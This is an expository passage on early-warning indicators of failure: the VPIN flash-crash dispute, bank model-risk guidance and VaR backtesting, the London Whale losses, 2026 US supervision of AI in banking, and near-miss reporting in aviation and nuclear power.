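The difficult step is classifying trades as purchases or sales, since ordinary trade data don't show who initiated a trade. In the original version, the researchers counted all of a minute's volume as buying if the price rose over that minute, and as selling if it fell. If the price didn't change, they reused the previous minute's label. This rule was crude, because an average minute in regular trading hours contained about 390 trades. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, replaced it with bulk volume classification, which splits each minute's volume according to the size of the price change. If the price rises a lot, nearly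 all the volume counts as buying, and if it doesn't change, half counts as buying and half as selling.

### Whether it peaked before the crash

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reported that VPIN had reached the highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sell program began. O'Hara told Cornell University's news service that VPIN had hit historic levels at least an hour before the crash. The three researchers proposed a futures contract tied to VPIN, which market makers could use to manage their risk and so stay in the market.

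Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recomputed VPIN from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010. They reproduced its rise on the day of the crash, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before prices collapsed. But VPIN had been above 0.53 on 26 earlier days, or 4.3% of the pre-crash days in their data, about one trading day a month. It reached its record high only after 3 p.m., when the crash was over.

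They also found that VPIN's value depended on where the first block happened to start. They shifted the starting point 100 contracts at a time and got 400 versions of VPIN for the day, with readings from 0.52 to 0.56 at 2:30. None of the 400 had reached a record by then.

The table gives Andersen and Bondarenko's counts of how many earlier days had a higher VPIN reading than the level reached at each of two moments on 6 May. A warning set to trigger at either level would also have triggered on those earlier days.

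| Alarm set at the reading for | Original VPIN | Bulk-volume VPIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1:30 p.m., an hour before the crash | 71 days (11.7%) | 189 days (31.2%) |
| 2:30 p.m., just before the crash | 26 days (4.3%) | 49 days (8.1%) |

An alarm set at the level the original VPIN had reached by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May would have gone off on 27 days, and only on 6 May would it have been right about a flash crash. That day, it would have gone off two minutes before the sell program started and 15 minutes before prices hit bottom. An alarm set to give another hour's warning would have produced 71 false alarms and one true one. These figures overstate how useful VPIN would have been, because the alarm levels were chosen with hindsight. However, the data cover the 2008 financial crisis, so some of the false alarms may have come on days when a trader had good reason to be careful.

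Part of the disagreement came from how each side counted extreme readings. Easley and colleagues ranked each reading against all previous readings and described the top 10%, 5% or 1% as extreme. Because VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, a reading in the top 1% would occur every second day if such readings were spread evenly, but there might be none for months if they clustered. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, therefore used only each day's highest reading. By this count, the bulk-volume version of VPIN entered its top 1% on about eight days a year and its top 10% on about one trading day in six. Easley and colleagues had suggested, as an example, that regulators might briefly halt the market when VPIN reached its top 10%.

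### Why busy trading raises VPIN

Andersen and Bondarenko's more fundamental objection is that VPIN rises when trading speeds up, even if buyers and sellers are no less balanced. They show this with a single block of 1,000 contracts, keeping the trades, their order and their prices the same and changing only the speed.

| Speed of trading | Minutes the block spans | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 |
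| 2 times | 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 2 | 0 |
| 4 times | 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 times | 2 | 0.8 |
| 6 times | 1 | 1 |

At the original speed, three minutes of buying cancel three minutes of selling. When trading is fast enough for the whole block to fit into one minute, the rule gives every trade the same label, so the imbalance is 1. At speeds in between, the imbalance varies erratically, depending on where the minute boundaries divide the trades.

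If a coin toss decided whether each minute counted as buying or selling, a block made up of Q minutes of equal volume would have an expected imbalance of roughly √(2/(πQ)) when Q is large. A normal block in regular hours spanned eight or nine minutes, which gives an exact value of about 0.27 from chance alone. The value is 0.5 for two or three minutes and 1 for one minute. On 6 May, every block from 2:10 p.m. onwards spanned at most three minutes, so the expected imbalance was already higher than normal before the sell program started. Between 2:40 and 2:55, blocks filled in less than a minute, so VPIN was bound to rise sharply regardless of who was buying or selling.

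Andersen and Bondarenko removed this effect by labelling equal amounts of volume instead of minutes. The indicator then showed nothing unusual on 6 May. Over the whole period it tended to be lower when markets were more volatile, which is the opposite of what a warning sign should do.

### The rejoinder and the answer

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, replied that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and conclusions they had never drawn. In the published version (2014), they added that independent research refuted the criticism. They also maintained that VPIN had stayed in the top 1% of its values for more than an hour before the crash, and that labelling trades one by one produces too many errors in fast markets.

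Andersen and Bondarenko answered that they had tested both the original version and the newer bulk-volume one. In their data, the original version was just inside the top 5% of its values an hour before the crash, a level it had stayed above for at least an hour on 39 previous days. It was still short of its top 1% when the crash began. They also compared both labelling methods with the true record of who had initiated each trade. Labelling trades one by one got 2.3% of E-mini volume wrong. The one-minute bulk method got 8.3% wrong and made more errors when prices were volatile, which is when people would most want to rely on the indicator.

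Andersen and Bondarenko have the better case that VPIN did not hit a record. They reproduced the rise that Easley and colleagues had described, reported how many earlier days had higher values, and offered their VPIN series to other researchers. It is harder to settle whether VPIN could warn of a future crash. Andersen and Bondarenko acknowledge that it might provide little information on calm days and still be informative when order flow becomes truly toxic. The data contain only one flash crash, so nobody could test this properly.

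The independent research was mostly two studies from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where López de Prado was a research affiliate. In one of them, the researchers searched 16,000 combinations of settings and found that, with well-chosen ones, volatility was above average after 93% of the occasions when VPIN entered its top 1%. Volatile periods tend to last, so almost any measure of current volatility will predict more of it. Andersen and Bondarenko ran the same test using the recent volatility of S&P 500 futures instead of VPIN, without tuning any settings. When volatility was in its top 5%, above-average volatility followed every time. The comparison is not exact, because the Berkeley researchers covered many different futures contracts, some of which may be harder to predict. Still, the 93% figure doesn't show that VPIN is useful unless VPIN beats the simpler measure on the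 same data.

### Comparing a new indicator with simple ones

Andersen and Bondarenko ran that comparison for the E-mini, measuring how much of the variation in volatility over the next 50 blocks, about a day of trading, each indicator explained by itself. One of the simple measures was the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the coming month.

| Indicator | Variation explained |
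|---|---|
| Original VPIN | 8% |
| Imbalance expected from coin tosses | 27% |
| Trading volume over the past day | 34% |
| Bulk-volume VPIN | 39% |
| VIX | 78% |

The coin-toss measure uses only the number of minutes in each block and contains no information about who was buying or selling. It still predicted volatility better than the original VPIN, so trying to identify buyers and sellers had made the forecast worse. Adding the original VPIN to a forecast based on trading volume raised the share of variation in volatility explained by only one percentage point. At a given volume, a higher VPIN was followed by slightly lower volatility.

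Bulk-volume VPIN predicted better than trading volume, but its formula includes the size of recent price changes. Andersen and Bondarenko regard it as a distorted measure of volatility and report that it adds nothing to a forecast that already uses recent volatility. An indicator can therefore predict well for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

The simple measures did not give a clear warning of the flash crash either. At 2 p.m. the VIX, divided by its average over the previous 21 days, was close to the top 1% of its values, while bulk-volume VPIN was only around its top 20%. But the VIX ratio may also reach its top 1% on many harmless days, as VPIN does. Even if it is a poor alarm, the ratio can serve as a benchmark that a new indicator has to outperform before anyone has a reason to adopt it.

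One variant of VPIN may deserve such a test. It keeps the sign of each block's imbalance, so buying and selling can cancel over time, and the result hardly depends on where the blocks start. On 6 May it showed selling begin to outweigh buying from 1 p.m., with a marked shift just after 2 p.m., about half an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko call this intriguing but warn that the measure may simply follow the price, in which case a trader could watch the price instead. The one-sided trading that Garcia Seuma found before crypto cascades may also simply follow the price.

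To compare the two indicators fairly, the analyst sets both to give the same number of false alarms per day or week, then counts how many failures each one catches and how early. The analyst can also look only at periods when the simple measure was at about the same level, and check whether the new indicator still separates those that ended in failure from those that didn't. As in tests for slower recovery, the analyst has to fix all settings beforehand.

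The comparison also matters to anyone combining several indicators. In the earlier worked example, a second, independent alarm raised the chance of a failure from 1.8% to about 24%. If the second alarm goes off whenever the first does, because both respond to heavy trading, the chance stays at 1.8%.

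## Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes in banking

Flash crashes are too rare for a proper test of VPIN, but banks can test many of their own models more easily. A model that estimates how much a trading desk could lose by the next day makes a prediction every working day, and the bank soon learns whether the prediction held. Banks can therefore build a useful record within months by comparing a model's predictions with what then happened, which is called outcomes analysis.

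In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should compare a model's predictions with outcomes. Less than a year later, traders at JPMorgan began making losses that would exceed $6 billion, although the bank had several of the right warnings. In April 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance that excludes the newest kinds of AI.

### What supervisors asked for in 2011

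In April 2011, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value investments and set how much capital to hold. A model can do harm if it contains errors, or if someone uses a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit.

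The supervisors first wanted each bank to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry lists the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned checks. The inputs can include the output of other models. Without the inventory, nobody can easily see that several models depend on the same data and could all go wrong together.

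They also wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who have a reason to look for a model's faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to have them fixed. Reviewers without influence can find a fault but fail to get it fixed, as did the engineers who wrote memos before the Three Mile Island accident.

The checking itself, called validation, had three parts:

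- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the theory, the data and the assumptions, and test how far the output moves when an input changes slightly.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check that the data and code are still correct, compare the model with alternative models, and study the cases in which people overruled it.
- **Outcomes analysis.** Staff compare the model's estimates with what happened, using ranges of acceptable error.

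Banks were to review each model at least once a year. The supervisors wanted the checks to continue in good times, when risk estimates tend to become too optimistic.

The supervisors' guidance on overrides is especially useful for catching slow failures. An override is a human decision to replace or reverse the model's output. The supervisors regarded any override as a sign that the model had a limitation or was not working as intended, and they asked banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. They said that a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, was "often a sign" that the model needed revision.

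Tracking how overrides turn out matters as much as counting them. Suppose a model predicts that 12% of a group of loan applicants will default, and loan officers override it and approve 200 of them. If about 24 default, the model was right and the officers added nothing. If only six default, the officers know something that the model leaves out. Overrides in the other direction are harder to check, because when an officer rejects an applicant whom the model would have approved, the bank never finds out whether that person would have repaid. A low override rate can mean that the model works well or that people have stopped checking it.

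The supervisors did not trust a model's users to find all its faults. Users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and they may assume that a model is safe because its results look good for the bank. A model that understates risk can both benefit a trader and make the bank's results look good.

### Counting the days when losses exceed the forecast

Backtesting is the form of outcomes analysis in which a bank compares a model's forecasts with results from a period not used to build the model. The best-known example is the backtesting of value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a desk has a one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% coverage, its losses should exceed $10 million on one trading day in 100. Each day with a larger loss is called an exception.

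The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of supervisors, published a standard version of the test in 1996. A bank counts the exceptions over 250 trading days, which is about a year. A sound model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 of them on average. If the exceptions are independent of one another, the chance of exactly k is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the chances for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%, so even a sound model reaches five or more about 11% of the time.

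The Basel Committee therefore used three zones: green for up to four exceptions, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. Under the 1996 rules, a bank had to hold capital equal to at least three times its VaR, and the multiple rose in steps from 3.4 at five exceptions to 4 at ten. Ten exceptions are strong evidence against a model, because a sound model has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching the red zone. Five are a reason to examine the model more closely.

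The test is much better at showing that a model is flawed than at showing that it is sound. The table gives the chance of leaving the green zone for a sound model and for two that underestimate the risk.

| True share of days with an exception | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound) | 2.5 | 11% |
| 2% | 5 | 56% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 87% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the expected rate has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The bank would then wait another year for a second full test, and markets may have changed by then. Large errors show up sooner. If daily results follow a bell curve and somebody mistakenly halves a correct VaR, exceptions occur on about 12% of days, and the fifth arrives after about 41 trading days on average.

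A backtesting alarm is still more likely to be correct than an alarm from the indicators for rare disasters, because bad models are more common than meltdowns or crashes. Suppose one VaR model in ten has an exception rate of 2% and the rest are sound. By Bayes' rule, a model that reaches five exceptions has about a 37% chance of being bad, whereas an alarm in the earlier worked example had a 1.8% chance of being correct.

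The total number of exceptions also leaves out information the bank already has. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to check whether exceptions cluster and whether losses fit the forecast at other levels, such as the loss that should be exceeded one day in 20. If the model is sound, the chance of another exception the day after one is still only 1%. Four exceptions in one week would leave the model in the green zone, but would suggest that it adjusts too slowly when markets become turbulent.

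### When outcomes take years to arrive

If a model predicts whether borrowers will default on five-year loans, the bank will make many more loans before it learns most of the outcomes. For such models, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to supplement backtesting with trend analysis and "early warning" metrics that start soon after a model goes into use. They did not prescribe formulas, but two common statistics illustrate the approach.

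Lenders often use the population stability index to check whether today's applicants resemble the people in the data behind the model. An analyst sorts applicants into bands, usually by credit score, and compares the share in each band now, a, with the original share, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e).

Suppose half of the original applicants were in a low-score band and half in a high-score band, and the split is now 70/30. The low band contributes 0.2 × ln(1.4) = 0.067 and the high band contributes −0.2 × ln(0.6) = 0.102, so the index is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher value means a major shift.

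A lender can compute the index on the first day because it doesn't use outcomes, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether the model is wrong. If the model correctly predicts that 8% of the low band and 2% of the high band will default, the shift from 50/50 to 70/30 raises expected defaults from 5% to 6.2%, and the model's forecast rises too. The model still works, although the lender may want to know that its customers have become riskier. A shift to 30/70 would also score 0.17, even though it would make the loans safer. If borrowers in every band started to default more often while the split stayed at 50/50, the index would stay at zero.

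Small samples cause false alarms as well. With ten bands and a large original sample, the index averages roughly 9 divided by the number of new applicants, even if nothing has changed. A branch with 90 applicants in a month would score about 0.1 by chance. The usual thresholds make sense only for a lender with many more applicants than that.

Once outcomes begin to arrive, a cumulative sum chart can detect a small, persistent error sooner than a check of each month by itself. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The analyst adds up the amounts by which results exceed the forecast, subtracts a small allowance each time, and never lets the total fall below zero:

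S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k).

Here x(t) is the result in month t, m is the forecast and k is the allowance. An alarm goes off when S passes h, a limit the analyst sets beforehand.

Suppose a model forecasts 100 defaults a month, with a standard deviation of 10. The allowance is 5 and the limit is 40.

| Month | Defaults | Change before the floor at zero | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | −2 | 0 |
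| 2 | 92 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | +7 | 7 |
| 4 | 109 | +4 | 11 |
| 5 | 116 | +11 | 22 |
| 6 | 104 | −1 | 21 |
| 7 | 118 | +13 | 34 |
| 8 | 113 | +8 | 42 |

The alarm goes off in month 8, although no month was two or more standard deviations above the forecast. A manager who looked at each month separately could have explained away each result.

If monthly errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 28 years and takes about eight months on average to detect a lasting rise of 10 defaults a month. A rule that uses only the latest month's error, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 25 months. The chart therefore detects the rise more than a year sooner without any new data. But defaults tend to rise together in a recession, so the errors are not independent, and false alarms will be more frequent than once in 28 years. The analyst should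 set the limit using past data that include a recession.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London held a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Traders elsewhere nicknamed one of them the London Whale because the positions were so large. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the episode. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value in the first three months of 2012 and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

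The bank's indicators reacted early. In January 2012 the portfolio helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior executives approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month, the bank gave the Chief Investment Office a new VaR model. The office's reported VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach ended while the traders kept adding to their positions.

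An internal JPMorgan task force later found that part of the drop came from a spreadsheet error. The developer had meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which is twice the average. This halved the measured change. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet would give 4.8% (10/210) instead of 9.5% (10/105). The lower measured volatility reduced the VaR. Staff also copied data into the spreadsheets by hand. The bank's model reviewers had noticed that this process was prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it, which it never fully did.

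Nine months earlier, the Federal Reserve and OCC had warned in SR 11-7 that spreadsheets built by users are particularly prone to model risk. They also said that until a bank fixes significant deficiencies in a model, it should either not use the model or use it only under very tight constraints. When a bank changes a model, they recommended testing the forecasts of both the old and new versions against actual results. JPMorgan had the old model's figure for comparison. When it returned to the old model in May, it raised the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

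Other indicators continued to give warnings after the VaR had fallen. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisories between January and April 2012. In April, the office exceeded one limit by more than 1,000%. That limit covered how much the portfolio would gain or lose from a small change in the price of default protection. In late February, a separate model had estimated a worst-case loss of $6.3 billion over a year. A risk officer in the office thought the numbers looked like "garbage". The estimate was close to the final loss partly by luck, because a worst-case estimate is not a forecast. But the gap between it and the VaR was large enough to justify investigating both models.

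Most of the 330 breaches gave managers the same information, because one growing position broke several limits day after day. Repetition also made the breaches look routine, much as foam strikes did in the shuttle programme. The bank raised limits or allowed the breaches to continue, and the head of the office did not tell the traders to stop until 23 March. By then, the portfolio was too large to sell quickly without moving prices against the bank. The subcommittee also found that JPMorgan had disclosed many of the breaches to the OCC in its regular reports, and that the OCC had not followed them up.

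Outcomes analysis works only if somebody independent of the people under review records the outcomes. A wrongly halved VaR should produce a run of exceptions in backtesting within about two months. But backtesting compares the forecast with the bank's own record of its profits and losses, and the traders were distorting that record. The subcommittee found that they had switched from valuing their positions at the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' quotes to using more favourable prices. By mid-March this hid $432 million of losses. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

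Like Turner's disasters, the Whale trades were investigated because they ended badly, so they are better evidence of how the bank responded to a breach than of how often breaches lead to losses. The bank adopted a new measure while the team that stood to benefit from it was in breach of a limit. A safer rule would be to keep calculating the old measure alongside the new one until the breach has ended and independent reviewers have explained why the two differ.

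### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its effort to reduce "unnecessary burden" on banks. The new text, SR 26-2, keeps the old title, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, but is much shorter.

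| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Describes supervisory expectations | Supervisors will not criticise a bank for non-compliance |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic is outside the definition of a model |
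| Frequent overrides | Often a sign that a model needs revision | Not mentioned |
| "Early warning" metrics | Very important alongside backtesting | Not mentioned |
| Shared data and assumptions | Part of aggregate risk | Part of aggregate risk |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Much of the old structure remains. Conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring are still the components of validation, and effective challenge still requires expertise, independence and influence. The supervisors describe a model inventory as common industry practice. They also kept the idea that a bank should assess its models together as well as individually, because shared data or a shared assumption can make several fail at once.

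The change in legal status is smaller than it looks, because SR 11-7 was also guidance, although supervisors expected banks to follow it. Under SR 26-2, supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". But a practice is easiest to prove unsafe once it has caused losses. An examiner now has weaker grounds to object if a bank skips its backtests in a good year, when a warning would be most useful.

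The guidance in SR 26-2 no longer mentions overrides. The nearest term is "overlay", which usually means an adjustment that a bank applies to a model's output, such as raising all its loss estimates by a tenth. An overlay can correct a known fault, but it doesn't show how often the people who use the model disagree with it. The supervisors may simply have cut detail, since nothing in SR 26-2 discourages banks from tracking overrides. Still, overrides are one of the few indicators that can reveal a problem before outcomes are known, and keeping them in the guidance would have taken only a sentence.

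In *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, the OCC also rescinded its handbook on model risk, its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models, and a 2021 statement on the models that banks use to detect money laundering.

### The gap left for AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from its guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles still apply to other AI models. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies leave each bank to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems using its own risk management.

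*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), a column in American Banker, defends this decision. A bank can fully examine a traditional credit model before using it, because the inputs and the method are fixed. AI vendors update their models continuously, and employees find uses the developers never expected, so validation before deployment is "nearly impossible". The column also points out that refusing to use AI carries risks, since attackers can use it against banks without waiting for approval. It concludes that banks must govern these tools even without specific guidance.

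This is a good reason not to demand complete validation in advance, but a weaker reason to leave these systems out of the guidance. Monitoring and outcomes analysis take place after deployment, and they matter more when a model keeps changing. Under SR 11-7, a bank that could not validate a model before using it was already expected to document the problem, tell senior managers and add other controls. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* suggests a similar arrangement, in which supervisors accept less certainty at the start in return for continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

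Another American Banker column, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticises the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. It notes that agents often work in chains, each taking the previous one's output as input, so an error can spread with nobody clearly responsible. The concern is reasonable, but the column exaggerates what banks lost. SR 11-7 defined a model by its quantitative output, so an agent that answers customers' letters might never have counted as one. For methods without quantitative output, the supervisors had asked only for "a rigorous control process".

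The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, including their "promise" and "potential". Its framework for examiners has sixteen components, including human control, performance monitoring, testing and vendor risk. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.

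Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC says a basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. This principle corrects a weakness in SR 26-2, which leaves out most rule-based software because it has no statistical or economic theory behind it. Knight Capital's order router was roughly this kind of software.

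The monitoring component is also relevant to slow failures. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Banks may adapt their model checks to systems that change quickly or give different answers to the same question. The summary contains no numerical thresholds comparable to Basel's five exceptions, and they would be hard to set until banks have records of how their agents perform.

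The framework places no obligations on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect them to use it to assess their own systems. The OCC also avoids implying "any requirement to aggregate" the risk from AI. For traditional models, the agencies kept the advice to look for data and assumptions that models share. Many banks are likely to buy agents built on the same few AI models, so the case for assessing the combined risk seems at least as strong for agents.

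Carter Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, had published its own examination questions and risk tiers. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, wrote the same month that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. According to a Law360 report, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee made a related demand, asking the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

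In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have issued it by early December. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. An examiner can ask how often a bank's staff reverse an agent's decisions, but federal guidance on model risk no longer calls for banks to track this.

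## Near-miss reporting in aviation and nuclear power

Airlines and nuclear plants have so few serious accidents that learning from accidents alone would take years, so they also study near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or late recovery. In the United States, people in aviation can report near misses to NASA, which has collected these reports since 1976. The US nuclear regulator estimates how close each event at a power plant came to damaging the reactor. These records help prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, at a place where air traffic controllers had been warning of a collision for more than a decade.

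### One report's path through NASA

In April 2024, an airliner was descending along the Potomac River towards Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when its collision-avoidance system warned of an aircraft, probably a helicopter, about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw it, and controllers had not mentioned it. The pilot reported the event to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and suggested keeping helicopters further from arriving planes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, reprinted the pilot's report in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on the 2025 collision.

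NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the people who file such reports: pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics, ground staff and drone crews. They can submit the form online or by mail.

The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, United warned its own pilots but had no way to pass such details on to other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to pay for a national system and asked NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the FAA chose NASA because people would not trust a system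 run by the agency that could punish them.

FAA rules prohibit the agency from using these reports in enforcement, but it can still record a violation it learns of in some other way. It waives the fine or licence suspension only if the person reported the violation within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

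The reporting form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details, which a NASA analyst may use to phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts also remove details that could identify the flight, so the public database gives the month of an event but not the day. Because of this anonymity, nobody can later ask the reporter another question. However, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

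Experienced pilots, controllers and other specialists read the reports to identify hazards. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA sends a bulletin or notice to whoever could fix it, such as the FAA or a manufacturer. It also discusses hazards in monthly teleconferences with the industry, but it can't order anyone to act.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received an average of about 11,000 reports a month in the first half of 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). Some years ago Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that her analysts read every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. Full processing included posting a summary in the public database, so the number of entries there is a poor guide to how often something happens. NASA researchers have begun to search the reports with language models,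 and *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes using the models to find out how crews recovered from trouble.

### How a near miss becomes a number

In 1978 outside experts recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse possible accident precursors. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme only after the Three Mile Island accident had shown how easily a warning could get lost among routine reports. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme estimates how likely each event was to lead to core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel).

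Some events disturb a running reactor, for example when a plant loses its outside power supply. Analysts then treat the disturbance as certain and calculate the chance that enough other equipment and human actions would also have failed to damage the core. In other cases, a piece of safety equipment was broken for a while but nothing happened that required it. For these, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted:

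increase in probability ≈ (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted.

Suppose a backup generator is broken for 94 days before a test reveals it, and the fault raises the yearly risk of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The added risk over those 94 days is 0.00002 × 94/365, or about 5 in a million. The NRC can use this figure to score a latent failure even if it never did any harm. But the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* explains that analysts count at most one year of exposure, so a fault hidden for six years scores no higher than one hidden for one year.

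The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* classifies an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, an important precursor at 1 in 10,000, and a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. For disturbances, the lowest threshold is higher at some plants so that routine shutdowns don't count as precursors.

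A windstorm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020 shows how the calculation works. According to the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021), a disturbance on the grid started the plant's two emergency diesel generators at 12:35. Fourteen minutes later the plant lost its outside power, the reactor shut down automatically and the generators took over. The storm had damaged all six power lines. The reactor still produced heat after it shut down, so the plant needed electricity to cool it. That evening, debris clogged a strainer in the water system that cools one of the generators, and operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours.

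The analysts took the loss of outside power as given. Using a computer model of the plant, they then added up the combinations of further failures that would have damaged the core. In the likeliest combination, both generators fail, two pumping systems that supply the reactor with water also fail, and operators don't restore power within 30 minutes:

P = P(generators fail) × P(pumps fail) × P(no power in time).

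Each probability assumes that the earlier failures have already happened. Illustrative values of 1%, 3% and 100% multiply to 0.0003. The NRC's estimate for this combination was close, at about 0.00028, or 35% of the total. The total of 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250, made the storm an important precursor.

That number depends on many judgements. Debris can clog both strainers at once, so the analysts assumed 12.6% of clogging events would affect both. They put the chance that operators would fail to bypass a clogged strainer at 1 in 1,000. They also gave the plant credit for portable backup equipment, added at US plants after the Fukushima accident, but assumed it would fail three times as often as permanently installed equipment. Without this credit, the total would have been about ten times higher. The preliminary estimate was 1 in 1,000, which would have made the event a significant precursor.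 The method is therefore better for ranking events than for deciding whether a close case crosses a threshold.

The estimate prompted the NRC to examine eight other plants, and it found that a similar storm would not raise their risk enough to justify immediate action. A year after the storm, the NRC sent every US plant *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021), which lists features that reduce the danger, such as a way to bypass clogged strainers and extra generators that don't need the same cooling water. The notice did not require any plant to add them.

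According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, of which 24 were selected for analysis by the NRC. The NRC identified ten precursors, including one that no plant had described in an event report. There were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. But two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator who merely counted precursors would miss this and give the Duane Arnold storm the same weight as an event 800 times less dangerous.

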